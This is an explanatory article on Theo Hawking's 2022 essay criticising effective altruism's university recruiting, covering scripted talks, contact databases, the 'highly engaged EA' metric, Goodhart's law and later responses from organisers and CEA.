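# "Bad Omens in Current Community Building" and the Critique of Effective Altruism's University Recruiting

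## What did Theo Hawking object to in how student groups recruited?

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* is an essay about how the effective altruism movement recruited university students. Theo Hawking, a pseudonymous writer whose profile reads "Pseudonymous pseudo-EA" (an "EA" is a person who identifies with the movement), published it on 12 May 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The essay argues that some student groups, in trying to engage as many newcomers as possible, were driving off people the movement badly needed. It drew more than 130 comments, many of them from current or former group organizers, a good number of whom shared the worry. Forum users have linked to it in more than fifty later posts and comments, the latest in June 2026, though linking to an essay doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it.

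### The groups and the recruiting funnel

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and act on them. Its members work on problems such as global health, farm animal welfare, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI. MaxDalton (2022) explains in *About this handbook* that they tend to agree on splitting resources between problems but not on how large each share should be. The movement's early publicity was largely about giving away money, often 10% of one's income, but by 2022 the student groups put more weight on choosing a career.

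That helps explain the interest in universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) trains and supports university groups, and in a 2021 update, *CEA grew a lot in the past year*, it said that those groups and its conferences had a strong record of getting people deeply interested and then into useful work. It based this on a survey by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that also funded community building (bringing people into the movement and keeping them there). A commenter on Hawking's essay gave practical reasons for recruiting students, who have free time and have not settled on a career. The commenter added that a few top campuses bring together people who will later be busy and scattered across many employers. *University/city groups*, a page on research into the movement's outreach, describes the groups as working alongside CEA with high levels of autonomy.

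CEA wanted more "highly engaged EAs", or HEAs, its label for people who care impartially about others, think very carefully about how best to help, and take significant action, most likely through their careers. It set a high bar on each count. Its staff decided whether someone qualified by interviewing them or looking for strong evidence, such as a job at a demanding organisation close to the movement. In the comments under the update, CEA's writer gave a best guess that the number of HEAs should grow by roughly 40% a year, and worried that much faster growth would leave no time to pass on habits such as questioning one's own beliefs.

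The figure was also used to report success. Giving What We Can's *Community building for effective altruism* cites CEA's 2020 review, which reported that a grant let an organiser at Brown University take the group from no highly engaged members one year to 37 the next. Another grant helped Stanford's group draw 195 people to its introductory fellowship.

An introductory fellowship is an unpaid weekly course of readings and discussion for newcomers. It comes in the middle of what organisers called the funnel, the series of steps from first contact to a change of career, with people dropping out at each one. One organiser, a co-founder of EA Croatia who had also observed the groups in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described the whole funnel in *A model for engagement growth in universities*.

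Recruiting starts with a table at the club fair, a website and laptop stickers, so that people likely to take to the ideas immediately can find the group early. Talks and one-to-one meetings come next, followed by reading groups and fellowships. CEA's guidance, *Types of groups*, highly recommended fellowships to any group with the capacity to run them. The EA Croatia co-founder found them useful for getting people to read a good deal without an organiser having to nag, and for seeing which newcomers were promising enough to involve further.

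The later stages were socials and retreats. The organiser wanted at least 30% of the people at any social to be highly engaged, and only 10 to 30% of the places on a retreat to go to promising newcomers. The theory was that newcomers would meet people who had rearranged their lives around the cause, hear others admire them, and start to think of doing the same. Too many newcomers on one retreat might instead spend their time with each other and amplify unsound objections. The organiser, who warns at the top of the post that they are not very certain of anything in it, also asks other organisers to hold themselves to high standards of reasoning, but admits that how to do so is "mostly a mystery".

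A later first-person account, *University EA groups need fixing* (2023), shows how the far end of the recruiting funnel could feel. The writer had about thirty one-to-one meetings at a conference, then went straight to a retreat. Almost everyone there talked about AI safety as the most important cause, and the writer nodded along and went home believing it too.

### Four friends and a first contact

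Hawking begins with four friends who did not become EAs. The first went to an introductory talk. She now works in a career recommended by 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers-advice organisation, and when she faces a large ethical question, she sometimes asks what an EA would do. But the talk and the movement's reputation gave her the sense that EA was "a bit totalising", something she could not half join, so she stayed out. One commenter thought she already had the qualities that matter most in an EA, whatever she called herself. Another said that if the talk had nudged her towards that career, it had worked.

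The second friend, at another university, took an introductory fellowship. In the first session, the organisers laid out the foundational arguments and asked for criticism. When he gave some, they thanked him but offered no reply that satisfied him, and they spent the following sessions building on the claims he had disputed. He now uses "too EA" to describe anything that seems to offer a free choice while steering people towards one answer.

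The third friend is a statistician with an offer to become a quantitative trader. He hopes to give some of his income to charity but wants nothing to do with EA recommendations, and he openly calls the movement a cult. That view was common among mathematicians at Hawking's university. As far as Hawking knows, he has never been to an EA event. The fourth friend has just started work in a field the movement cares about, which focuses on people alive today rather than the far future. She lives in a city full of EAs but has never come across an event in her area.

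Hawking seemed an ideal recruit, having known of effective altruism for years and read much of the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality popular in the movement. At university, Hawking looked up the local group and found an advertisement offering a walk with a committee member, who would talk about effective altruism and give career advice. Every society was trying to seem friendly, but this one seemed to be trying too hard, like a student religious group. Then some other students said confidently that EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income, and that was enough to put Hawking off. Hawking was later drawn towards the movement by older EAs who reasoned well and never tried to convert anyone.

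This sample comes from one person's circle and was picked because its members stayed out, so it cannot show how common such reactions were or how many students were happy with the same talks and fellowships. The reactions are also more mixed than the essay's thesis suggests. Only the first two friends had attended anything. The third was put off mostly by rumour, which also accounted for a good part of Hawking's reaction. The fourth complained of too little outreach, at least for her interests. None of the five mentions a script or a database, the two practices that Hawking goes on to criticise most concretely.

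### Scripts and contact databases

Those complaints come from what Hawking had seen and heard of organisers at work. Some introduced newcomers to EA by reading out a prepared text. Hawking found this off-putting and was struck that organisers did not see why anyone would. Speaking hypothetically, a friend said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to persuade him by reading out a speech someone else had written, even if the group's beliefs were harmless.

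When a commenter asked for an example of a script, Hawking pointed to two published ones: a talk transcript from the Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups, and a set of slides with suggested wording from EA Groups. Hawking granted that both encouraged organisers to adapt them, but doubted that many did, and thought a listener might spot the borrowed text anyway. Another script, Jeyapragasan's *Intro to Effective Altruism Presentation Script (~35 Min Version)*, runs slide by slide, with the parts an organiser should personalise in bold. To fill an hour, it suggests following the talk with questions and, optionally, a session on the introductory fellowship.

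The commenter who had asked became less worried after seeing the examples, having imagined someone working through a sales script in a private conversation. A standard talk to a room seemed unobjectionable to this commenter, especially if the speaker made clear that the group belonged to a global movement, just as a local chapter of a climate lobby might use a talk from its national office. Another commenter replied that groups also used scripts in small discussions. This matters to the complaint because people in a small discussion expect a response to what they have just said, which a prepared text cannot give.

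The contact database provoked more argument. Groups kept notes on students in a CRM (customer relationship manager), software that businesses use to keep track of clients. EA Switzerland wanted its CRM to give staff and selected local leaders a central overview of its members, events and programmes, according to its *Airtable CRM Guide*. Hawking objected to committee members who wrote up the details of a conversation without asking and were then surprised that the student minded.

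Several people in the thread thought this kind of record-keeping was ordinary. Fraternities and sororities track who comes to which event, and student papers track who has written enough articles to join the staff. Someone who had run recruitment for a sorority said they had kept a file like this called "Potential New Member Sheet". The same person, who had about five years' experience in community organising, added that scripted one-to-ones, introductory talks and counting new members were all standard methods, and suspected that EA groups were using them badly. But this person also called the methods "sales-y" and noted that EA groups ask people to change careers and take up unusual beliefs. Students who don't mind a sorority tracking their attendance may still object to an EA group keeping notes on their moral views.

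Another commenter had mixed feelings about using a CRM. It seemed like basic good practice, but the commenter's own student group had never had one, and it would have felt a bit creepy. On the other hand, the commenter noted, student groups lose their leaders every few years, and records help them survive. Asking first seems to remove most of the difficulty. The former sorority recruiter now worked with a group that discusses sensitive subjects. Its organisers tell people they would like to introduce them to others with things in common, and ask whether they may take notes. Nobody in the thread explained why a student group could not do the same.

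Commenters did not settle whether keeping notes on students without asking them was also illegal in Europe. One called the practice "borderline illegal", but said they had only a layperson's understanding and might be wrong. Another saw no reason why organisers could not rely on "legitimate interest", a ground for holding personal data without consent under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data law. Even if that ground applied, the regulation also generally requires anyone who collects data from people to tell them about it, and the students were upset because they had not been told.

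### Persuasion, and criticism without an answer

Hawking thought both practices came from a habit of persuading students when organisers should have been explaining ideas and leaving students to think. One organiser admitted that if there were a series of moves that would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. This is only one remark, but it fits the second friend's experience of a discussion whose conclusion the organisers seemed to have decided beforehand.

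A commenter who liked the essay was unconvinced on this point. The commenter argued that someone who believes a thing is important but pretends not to want to change anyone's mind looks insincere, and that curious people may well prefer an open attempt to persuade them. On this view, the facilitators' fault was having no good answers. Another reader agreed but still bristled when near-strangers brought up what was good or bad for him or her, particularly at a freshers' fair, where it felt like missionary work. Both readers would have wanted the facilitators to deal with the objection.

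Facilitators have some excuse. One commenter, who had led Bible study groups and by their own account done it badly, recalled how hard it was to allow disagreement while keeping to the topic. Another said that newcomers often bring up authors and arguments the discussion leader has never heard of, so the leader can only honestly promise to go and read them. That excuses having no answer in the first session, but not failing ever to come back to the point, which was the friend's real complaint. A commenter who was otherwise sympathetic to organisers could think of few worse signals to send to a bright, curious person, and would have settled for "I don't know" or a pointer to where others had discussed the question.

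Organisers' inexperience may explain some of this. Hawking found it odd that people who had known of effective altruism for only "single digit months" were running groups, often with significant resources and instructions to grow them. CEA staff said in the thread that their new training programme for organisers treated 25 hours with the ideas as the minimum before helping to start a group.

Some outsiders were suspicious of the focus on students itself, an objection Hawking had not made. A data scientist in their thirties, who had just signed up for an online introductory course, understood the practical reasons for it but still thought that such aggressive recruiting of young people could seem "a bit predatory". Another commenter went through the usual reasons, including that people early in their careers are easier to influence. This helps recruiters, but it is also a reason for others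 to be wary.

### Free books and the freshers' fair

The word "cult" appears throughout the thread, and commenters cited free books as one of the reasons. A former EA London staff member recalled someone in 2018 comparing the giveaways to free Bibles. An organiser in Boston lent books instead, which cost less and suggested that readers might finish a book and return it. Others thought the worry was exaggerated. One had collected more than fifty free books at college events, mostly on politics, economics and philosophy, including Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill. Someone replied, and this seems right, that a free book is unremarkable unless the giver presents it as the way to think about morality.

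The closest thing to a count came from an organiser who posts as Jamie B and had been building the EA community in Cambridge, England, since 2015. Less than a year before the essay appeared, a separate table devoted to a single problem happened to be just past the EA table at a freshers' fair, where student societies recruit new members. The people running the second table overheard about ten groups of three saying that EA was a cult. Between 2,000 and 3,000 people walked by, so these thirty or so were 1 to 1.5% of them. Friends of friends later told Jamie B that the free books, all by long-standing members of the movement, felt like doctrine, and that joining seemed to be all or nothing.

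It is hard to say whether thirty is a lot, because nobody recorded how many people said such things out of earshot, how many of the passers-by had stopped at the EA table, or what they said about other societies. One commenter was reluctant to conclude much from what a few 18-year-olds said after a few minutes at a stall, and would rather have heard from capable people who shared some of the movement's goals, had thought hard about it, and had decided against joining. Jamie B answered that many Cambridge students go on to influential careers, and that even those who did not start such talk would hear it. Many of the students overheard seemed to have encountered EA before that day, and not all were first-years, so they may have known the group by reputation before they saw its table. By the time anyone asked about this, too much time had passed to check.

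## Why would persuading people quickly bring in the wrong people?

Hawking thought the students most likely to be put off had abilities the movement was short of, so losing them did more harm than losing students much like those who stayed. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* reaches this conclusion in several steps, some better supported than others.

### The missing talents

People in the movement often said that it lacked talent, yet its organisations had far more applicants than jobs. Hawking inferred that it must be short of particular kinds of people. To find out which, Hawking turned to the Leaders Forum, a meeting of senior staff from organisations in the movement. Its attendees had named these needs, in order:

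1. government and policy experts
2. management
3. the ability to work out what matters most and set the right priorities
4. skills in entrepreneurship and founding organisations
5. one-on-one social skills and emotional intelligence
6. technical expertise in machine learning and AI

A commenter pointed out that the list was nearly three years old. It came from a mid-2019 survey with only 33 respondents. But the survey had asked about the next five years, and the needs don't seem to have changed much since. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, leadership, management, and government and policy expertise still stood out, as did skill with the media. The 2024 respondents weren't representative either, since the organisers had chosen attendees with decisions about branding and funding in mind.

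It is less clear that recruiting methods caused the shortage. Another commenter on Hawking's essay thought at least four of the six needs would be easier to meet among professionals than at universities. Few twenty-year-olds have experience managing people or founding organizations, so a movement that recruits mainly students would be short of managers for years even if its groups didn't put anyone off.

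### Alice and Bob

Hawking suspected that people who excel at some of the listed skills are less likely to get involved quickly. This is clearest for the third skill, working out what matters most. Someone good at that will probably look for flaws in an argument, and may need time before taking existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) seriously. The case is much weaker for the other skills. Hawking guessed that future officials and entrepreneurs would dislike scripts and databases, but gave no reason why a good manager should be slow to accept an argument. One commenter agreed that sceptical, independent people are often entrepreneurial, but added that they are not usually "joiners". If so, many would stay out however the organisers behaved.

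Hawking illustrates the difference with two invented students at the first session of an introductory fellowship. Alice has argued with communists, far-right students and cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and she expects people with a new worldview to have arguments that an undergraduate can't answer on the spot. Pledging 10% of income reminds her of a church tithe, and she has heard about the weekend retreats. Still, she sees that the work would be important if the arguments were right, so she suspends judgement and disputes some of the assumptions. Like Hawking's second friend, she gets thanks but no real answer. She is unimpressed and presumably does not come back.

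Bob came to university feeling aimless and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him because they seem to offer important work and a close group of friends who share his values. He isn't sure they are right and doesn't know how he would tell if they were wrong. But the organisers keep talking about good reasoning and top researchers, and he wants to believe them. An organiser with a free hour may well prefer to talk to Bob about running a group than to Alice about the foundations of ethics. Hawking accepts that this might be the right choice in a given case, but worries about what happens when hundreds of organisers make it.

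The commenter who had doubted the value of remarks overheard at a freshers' fair called both characters "the merest speculation". One could as easily tell a story about "Cindy" and "Dennis", in which the independent sceptic likes effective altruism and the aimless believer leaves for another table. The objection is fair, because long arguments about how to do good might well appeal to people who enjoy arguing, and a student who mainly wants to belong somewhere can join a society that involves less reading.

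*Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena*, a Forum post from December 2022, makes the same complaint more generally. Its writer, who trained as an economist, says people in the movement believe some theories on intuition and anecdote, including the theory that the movement selects for uncritical people. The writer compares this with the claim that minimum wages raise unemployment. That claim had a successful theory and statistical studies behind it, which is much more support than a story about two imaginary students has, and the writer now thinks it is probably wrong.

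Someone replied to the post that their belief came from meeting new recruits and organisers, not from a neat theory. Some of their friends agreed with effective altruism but avoided the local group because it seemed to want to make "EA bots". The post's writer had spent two years organising at a university and had found the people who got excited to be smart, curious and very good critical thinkers. Neither had counted anything, so the exchange does little to settle the question. The person replying also asked whether the same scepticism should extend to the claim that university groups do much good. It should, since that claim also rests on guesses about how students respond to persuasion.

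Another commenter on Hawking's essay thought the facilitators in the story were unpersuasive rather than too zealous. On that reading, groups need better answers but don't need to change their goals. Both explanations could be true, though, because an organiser who wants as many committed members as possible has little reason to spend an evening preparing a reply for one doubter when five other people in the room already agree. Lack of time could produce the same neglect, as one reply to Hawking argued.

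### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The number of HEAs may be some indication of a group's health while nobody is trying to raise it, because a thoughtful group will probably produce some committed members. When organisers try to raise the number, they may do it in ways that make the group no more thoughtful, or even less so.

Hawking thought this happened as the goal passed from one group of people to another. Those at the centre of the movement had pictured a larger community that also reasoned and coordinated well. A student a year or so into university heard only that they should make other people enthusiastic and have more HEAs by the end of the year. Hawking thought that the closer an organiser came to the largest possible number of HEAs, the more likely they were to have given up something else of value.

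In principle, CEA's definition should have protected against this, because it required careful thought as well as commitment. After one session, Bob would not meet it. Hawking's argument therefore holds only if organisers used a cruder standard than CEA's, or if CEA's staff mistook agreement for careful thought.

One commenter described how the second mistake could happen, in reply to someone who said the movement reasoned quite well by the standards of the wider world and doubted that it had been selecting against good reasoning. The commenter wrote that the ideas themselves may attract careful people while some recruiting practices slightly select against them. Recruiters who want good reasoning, the commenter argued, tend in practice to look for people who voice positions the recruiters already find convincing, which "functionally selects more for deference than good epistemics". Deference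 here means adopting a conclusion because trusted people hold it, without judging the argument, and epistemics means how well a person or group forms beliefs.

Hawking, by contrast, mostly writes about speed, describing people who "pretty quickly accept" the arguments. But a student may agree at once without deferring to anyone, because she worked through the same argument years ago, and another may hold out for months and then give in because all his friends believe it. Bob's problem is deference more than speed. If the commenter is right, slowing recruitment would not help much by itself.

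Aaron Gertler, who had started Yale's group in 2014, thought Hawking had misjudged what the movement's leaders wanted. Gertler had seen discussions of more than 100 candidates for jobs or funding, and in most of them how a person thought mattered far more than how closely they agreed. Another commenter, drawing on about five cases, said that standards seemed looser when leaders were hiring community builders, and that friendliness, productivity and familiarity with effective altruism counted for more. Gertler conceded that the original claim was too broad, and added that a group may have only one plausible candidate to lead it. Gertler also granted that agreement is easier to measure than good thinking, and so easier to select for by mistake. This exchange is reassuring about who gets hired, but it doesn't address people who leave early in the recruiting process, as Alice did.

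Another commenter had recently talked to organisers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania. Most seemed well aware that engagement differs from ability. They said they were looking for people who would do good research, take good jobs or start exciting projects. The commenter acknowledged that the organisers might have talked differently to someone else. If the report is accurate, it is evidence against the idea that groups everywhere were chasing HEAs. However, Hawking was more worried about new groups with inexperienced leaders than about established ones.

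The same commenter objected that the HEA figure measures alignment (agreement with the movement's aims) and leaves out competence. Four community builders developed this point later in 2022, in an essay for the Red Team Challenge, a programme in which people looked for faults in ideas they might otherwise support. They argued that finding HEAs and starting people on high-impact careers are different tasks. A group can judge alignment by who turns up and does the reading, but leadership or insight is much harder to spot.

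At one point, "Bad Omens in Current Community Building" calls highly engaged effective altruists and highly impactful people "mutually exclusive categories". That can't be right, since plenty of people could be both, and it later says only that selecting for both is hard. Its example of Charlotte, an invented student, is more convincing. She becomes steadily more involved over her last 18 months at university, then plans to spend a year working and travelling and to take a graduate job outside the movement. Her group could report a success when she graduates, years before anyone could know whether she had done much good.

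Hawking did not want groups to give up on highly engaged EAs (HEAs) altogether. He thought that in AI safety, one person who does the work is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who only think it sounds important. He was less sure that one HEA in government was worth more than a hundred civil servants who had seriously considered the ideas and would take a call. The problem with counting HEAs is that one HEA is easier to point to as a success than those hundred civil servants.

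### Why organisers would not notice

Organisers can count the people who stay, but they rarely find out why someone came to one talk and never returned. Hawking adds that asking may not help much, because someone who found the group too zealous has reason to give a vague answer to end the conversation. People put off by rumours before their first talk never appear in the group's records.

One commenter asked how many people a pushy tactic would have to leave with a slightly worse opinion of the movement before it did more harm than good, if it also gained one HEA of average ability. Nobody in the thread gave a figure, and an organiser wouldn't know how many people had formed a worse opinion anyway.

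*Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena* gives a real example of this kind of decision. When first talking to people about effective altruism, its writer leaves out animal welfare, the topic that reliably puts off the most people. The writer sees more people come to events as a result, guesses that the omission has almost no bad effects later, and wants systematic evidence of harm before giving up a clear benefit. That is reasonable, but such evidence would be hard to get, so organisers who follow this rule will nearly always choose the visible gain.

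### How far the membership could shift

Hawking thought growth would make the problem worse, and gave a numerical example. An organiser finds a method that produces ten HEAs a year, two of whom become organisers. If each organiser serves for one year, there will be 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 organisers over five years, and together they will bring in 310 recruits. More than half of these, 160, will have joined in the last year.

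Now suppose that a slower organiser recruits four people a year, one of whom takes over. This organiser and their successors would bring in 20 people over the same five years. About 94% of the new members would have come through the faster method, whether or not it is better. Real groups would soon run out of willing students, but the method that spreads most easily would still have a large advantage.

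A second invented example shows how this could change the mix of people in a group. Suppose 100 Alices and 100 Bobs come to a first session, and 10% of the Alices and 30% of the Bobs stay. The group then has 10 Alices and 30 Bobs, so a quarter of its members are Alices. How the mix changes after that depends on who comes to the next first session.

| Share of Alices among members | If newcomers are always half Alices | If newcomers resemble the current members |
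|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 25% | 25% |
| After the second round | 25% | 10% |
| After the third round | 25% | about 4% |

In the right-hand column, the second round begins with 50 Alices and 150 Bobs. Five Alices and 45 Bobs stay, so one in ten of those who stay is an Alice. In the left-hand column, the group loses Alices at the same rate every year, but their share never falls below a quarter.

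Hawking says that the effects "will compound across the entire community", which fits the right-hand column. The essay gives some reason to expect organisers to resemble each other, because they attract successors who like their methods, and methods that are easy to learn spread fastest. It gives much less reason to think that newcomers will resemble the organisers, since most of the first-years who arrive each autumn have never met the committee. Reputation might connect the two, because a student who leaves early may put off sceptical friends by telling them the group is a cult. That is plausible, but Hawking offers no evidence of how often it happens.

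The movement's overall makeup could still change without any compounding. If it starts with 300 members, half of them Alices, and adds the 310 recruits from the growth example, a quarter of them Alices, the share of Alices falls from 50% to about 37%.

However, those 310 recruits would include about 78 Alices, nearly four times as many people as the slower organiser recruits in total. If the movement's problem is a shortage of such people, the faster method does better. The case for it is stronger still for anyone who expects advanced AI soon and cares most about how many capable people are working on it in the next few years. One commenter made this argument for fast growth but thought that, if it brought in the wrong people, it might be better to aim to double the number of top AI safety researchers every 18 months than to double HEAs every 12. Over three years, that would mean fourfold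 growth instead of eightfold.

Hawking's best answer would be to look at everyone who left. At the invented rates, a group would have to put about 1,550 students through a first session to find 310 recruits, and nearly 700 Alices would leave. This hardly matters if they lose only an evening, but it matters a great deal if they would have joined later or if they warn their friends.

The figures also help separate three claims: that good people leave, that the mix of members changes, and that members start to reason less well. If everyone else leaves at the same rate as the good people, the mix stays the same. Hawking's prediction that the typical HEA would become less rigorous could come true simply because Bobs outnumbered Alices, even if nobody's reasoning got worse. Members might also start to reason less well themselves, perhaps because nobody is left to object. Hawking worried most about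 damage to how the group as a whole reasons, but reported only "little traces" of it and did not feel able to say with confidence that it was happening.

### Reasons to make it a priority

Hawking gave three reasons to care about how student groups behave, even for readers who accept much of this criticism but think AI safety research matters more.

One of Hawking's arguments is that a few AI safety researchers account for most of the field's impact, and that these few reason unusually well. Recruiting in a way that repels good reasoners would then risk "trading the best for the worst". Hawking does not show that impact and good reasoning are linked, though it seems likely enough. It is more doubtful that a clumsy student group would keep the best people out of the field, since they might discover AI safety through their own reading, as Hawking discovered effective altruism before university.

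Another reason was that most groups in history, scientists included, have been wrong about something important, so the movement probably is too. It would be bad to put off the people who could find the mistake. Outsiders can also find mistakes, but they may not bother to report them. Hawking knew people with useful criticisms who wouldn't write them up even for pay, because the group had ignored their early objections and they no longer cared much about effective altruism. If that is common, this is probably the strongest of the three reasons. It doesn't depend on how many such people there are, because one important correction could be as valuable as many recruits.

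Finally, Hawking asked readers to imagine a world in which student groups were selecting against valuable traits, and suggested that it might look roughly like the actual one. But if the movement would look the same with or without the problem, how it looks is not evidence for or against the problem. Someone who initially gave the problem a 30% chance should still give it 30%.

The question still deserves some research, as long as the possible harm is large and investigating it takes fairly little effort. Hawking mostly draws this modest conclusion, and says the movement could lower the priority again if the problem turned out to be small. The same reasoning would justify looking into the opposite problem, that groups were too timid and losing people who would have welcomed a firmer push.

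## What did Hawking advise, and how did community builders respond?

Hawking warned organisers that following the advice as written would "only sort of help". Hawking did not know their constraints, and worried that they would fix the listed problems but keep missing ones nobody had pointed out yet. Choosing thoughtful students for the introductory fellowship wouldn't be enough either, because the group might still put some of them off later and others would never apply.

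### What organisers should change

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* mainly advised against thinking in terms of producing HEAs. It said senior people in the movement should praise an organiser who produced a lot of HEAs, but also coach and monitor them, and become more suspicious as the number rose. This would be hard on an organiser who was simply good at the job. One reader thought there was probably some definition of an HEA for which maximising the number was the best practical strategy, because people find more complicated goals harder to follow. Hawking had no other measure to offer, but another commenter suggested judging groups on results that are harder to fake, for instance in a yearly contest where teams ran a real project and outsiders estimated how much good it had done.

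As a rule of thumb, Hawking advised organisers to drop any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. Those who had seen nothing wrong with scripts or unannounced note-taking were advised to ask a few friends outside the movement before trying anything new. Asking takes almost no effort, although an organiser's friends are probably more forgiving than strangers.

Hawking also advised groups to seek criticism from people who had left, perhaps by offering former fellows pizza in exchange for feedback. Groups should ask all of them, including those who had not seemed promising, because anyone can pass on a bad impression. Newcomers tend to find organisers more authoritative than organisers realise, so organisers usually have to ask for criticism or reward it publicly, not just be open to it. A commenter added a technique from someone who had researched the subject, which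 is to guess the person's main criticism of you and mention it when you ask for feedback.

Hawking also proposed a separate organisation to scrutinise both the outreach strategies of CEA and Open Philanthropy and the activities of individual groups. A commenter who had been talking to organisers gave a good reason for one, saying that many already knew about these problems but found it very awkward to tell friends at their own or other universities that they were doing harm.

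The last major piece of advice was not to make friendship or respect depend on what people said they believed. Free pizza for coming to a discussion was fine. But if students could get respect and a group of friends only by saying that AI safety seemed important, some would say it for that reason. This advice is hard to follow because a group can reward agreement without meaning to.

Hawking wanted more events that presented ideas without trying to persuade. Commenters suggested replacing some reading groups with working groups, in which students would investigate a question or check the movement's claims. One commenter who had proposed research projects to their own group found the members unreceptive, mainly because of the time and the "boringness". Another liked the idea but would "absolutely not have wanted to do that as a student". So a format designed for Alice, Hawking's imagined sceptic,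 might attract very few people.

One commenter thought some alienation was unavoidable. People are wary of free books and career advice because they suspect that a group putting so much into them wants a lot in return, and the commenter thought this suspicion was basically right. Better manners would not have removed this concern for Hawking's first friend, who stayed away because effective altruism seemed to ask for too much.

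### Too little time, or the wrong target?

James Aung worked at the Global Challenges Project, which had published one of the scripts Hawking pointed to. He agreed with all of Hawking's specific advice but disagreed about the cause of the problem. He wrote that most organisers had a few hours a week to spare from their degrees, found the work stressful, and talked to people who already agreed because it was easier. He did not have the impression that they were trying very hard to produce HEAs, and thought most groups were too small and chaotic to optimise for anything, though he asked for counterexamples. If he was right, groups needed more resources so that somebody had time for someone like Alice.

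Aung also advised organisers to see their job as giving people a chance to engage with the ideas, and to accept that some would disagree. He urged patience, because people in a hurry are tempted to persuade when they should explain. He admitted that he had done outreach badly when he was new to the movement. He said this was because the ideas had seemed so important and obvious that he couldn't understand why others did not accept them, a kind of zeal that more free time would not have cured.

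One test of the two explanations would be to give some groups more paid time without changing how they were judged. If Aung is right, organisers would spend some of the extra hours answering objections, and more sceptics would come back. If Hawking is right, they would run more talks and fellowships and lose sceptics at much the same rate. The reverse test would be to stop counting HEAs in some groups without giving them more time, in which case Aung would expect little to change. Both tests would require records of what happened to newcomers who raised an objection in the first session, which nobody in the thread had kept.

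In practice, the two are hard to separate because a funder that pays for more of an organiser's time will usually expect to see results.

### Who could start a group

CEA was already offering new groups more help through the University Group Accelerator Program, which trained organisers and gave them a mentor. A group needed at least two organisers, but only one had to meet the programme's 25-hour minimum, and an introductory fellowship was enough to do so. Over eight weeks, 25 hours is about three hours a week, so a student could first hear of effective altruism in one term and help start a group in the next.

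A commenter who was mentoring organisers in Texas doubted that this was enough for most people, who might repeat what they had read by rote and be unable to deal with concerns. The commenter also asked what the 25 hours had to include, since a student could spend most of them talking with other beginners. The commenter wanted CEA to consider interviewing organisers and teaching them how to handle objections, even if only by promising to come back to a point after the session.

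CEA's staff replied that they often thought the minimum should be higher, but that some excellent organisers had come straight from an introductory fellowship. They also screened applicants further, including on the quality of what they had read. They hoped to publish the training materials and would welcome criticism of them. The commenter was pleased with this, and asked whether those organisers seemed excellent because of how they reasoned, how far they agreed, or some relevant skill. The question got no reply, but it matters because a screening process that favoured agreement could easily let through someone like Bob, the eager believer in Hawking's story.

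### The president of Columbia's group

In August 2023, Dave Banerjee, who had recently resigned as president of Columbia's group, published *University EA groups need fixing*. He had joined because a rumour that the group was a cult intrigued him. Three months after he got involved, the movement flew him to San Francisco for a conference and retreat, and he came home convinced that AI safety was the most important cause.

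Banerjee thought retreats stopped people guarding against bad arguments. Disagreeing with the organisers in an unfamiliar place felt risky. For five days he heard confident claims about subjects he knew little about, with no time to read the counterarguments, and anyone who checked afterwards would have to overcome a strong first impression. Selection is another reason for caution, though he does not mention it. The retreat was for longtermist community builders, who give great weight to the effects of their actions on the far future, so their near-agreement about AI is weak evidence that they were right.

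Back among other members of the movement, Banerjee found that people approved when he said he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety. Later, when he said he might not be, he had to explain himself, while those who did prioritise AI safety were never asked for their reasons. A year earlier, Hawking had warned of something similar. Banerjee says it took him several months to "sober up", and that he realised he had been duped after rereading some criticisms of the movement, including "Bad Omens", which had evidently not been enough the first time he read it. This is unusually direct testimony that Hawking's essay affected an organiser, but it is not fully independent support for Hawking, since Banerjee may have come to see his own experience in the essay's terms.

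As president, Banerjee treated newcomers much the same way. In the last week of an introductory fellowship, he asked his five participants what they thought was the world's most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who said AI safety to apply for conferences, advanced fellowships and workshops run by Aung's organisation, and did not follow up with the other three.

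Neither of the two had a background in AI, and Banerjee took this as a sign that something had probably gone wrong. That inference is too quick, because a student can have sensible reasons for worrying about AI without having studied it, just as one can about the climate. It would have been more useful to know the two students' reasons, but he does not report asking for them. His neglect of the other three is better evidence of a problem, because he chose whom to spend time on according to their answers.

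Banerjee's account also bears on the disagreement between Hawking and Aung. He was paid an amount he calls "outrageous" and still put his effort into the people who agreed, but nobody seems to have set him a target. He ran a retreat for new members from four universities because he thought good community builders did that. When none of them took effective altruism seriously afterwards, he felt he had failed, even though he knew that convincing them wasn't necessarily the goal. One organiser's experience can't settle the disagreement, but an informal idea of success seems to have had the effect Hawking feared from an official measure.

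He argued that groups should pay organisers much less, or pay only those who needed the money. He said other student clubs ran on volunteers, and he expected the campus newspaper to attack the group if it found out that organisers were paid. He also said that most organisers came from wealthy backgrounds and that being paid had not made him take the role more seriously. He suggested paying $15 an hour if a survey of paid organisers showed that the money helped somewhat, and nothing if it did not.

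Banerjee called the groups he knew best "factories" for people who care about existential risk, but he suspected he was overestimating facilitators' influence. Perhaps the students who became deeply involved already had a similar worldview. If so, the fellowship mostly sorted students by the views they already held, and those drawn to global health or animals in the early weeks left when the later weeks turned to extinction and AI. This possibility weakens his complaint about manipulation but is consistent with Hawking's worry about who stays.

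William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that it is far easier for a local group to count new AI safety researchers than to count people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He proposed that AI safety have its own movement.

### CEA's reply

Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, answered Banerjee in a personal capacity. She wrote that about the most common reason CEA refused to support a group was that its organisers agreed with the movement's ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. CEA told these applicants to read more and apply again. In interviews, its staff tested how applicants responded to several counterarguments. McCurdy admitted that CEA made mistakes in this process, and that it sometimes accepted people who did not understand some important arguments, because students are still learning.

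This is the best evidence that CEA was trying to keep out organisers like Bob, and it suggests that a fair number of them were applying. But McCurdy gave no figures, and no one can tell from an initial interview how an organiser will treat a sceptical first-year several months later.

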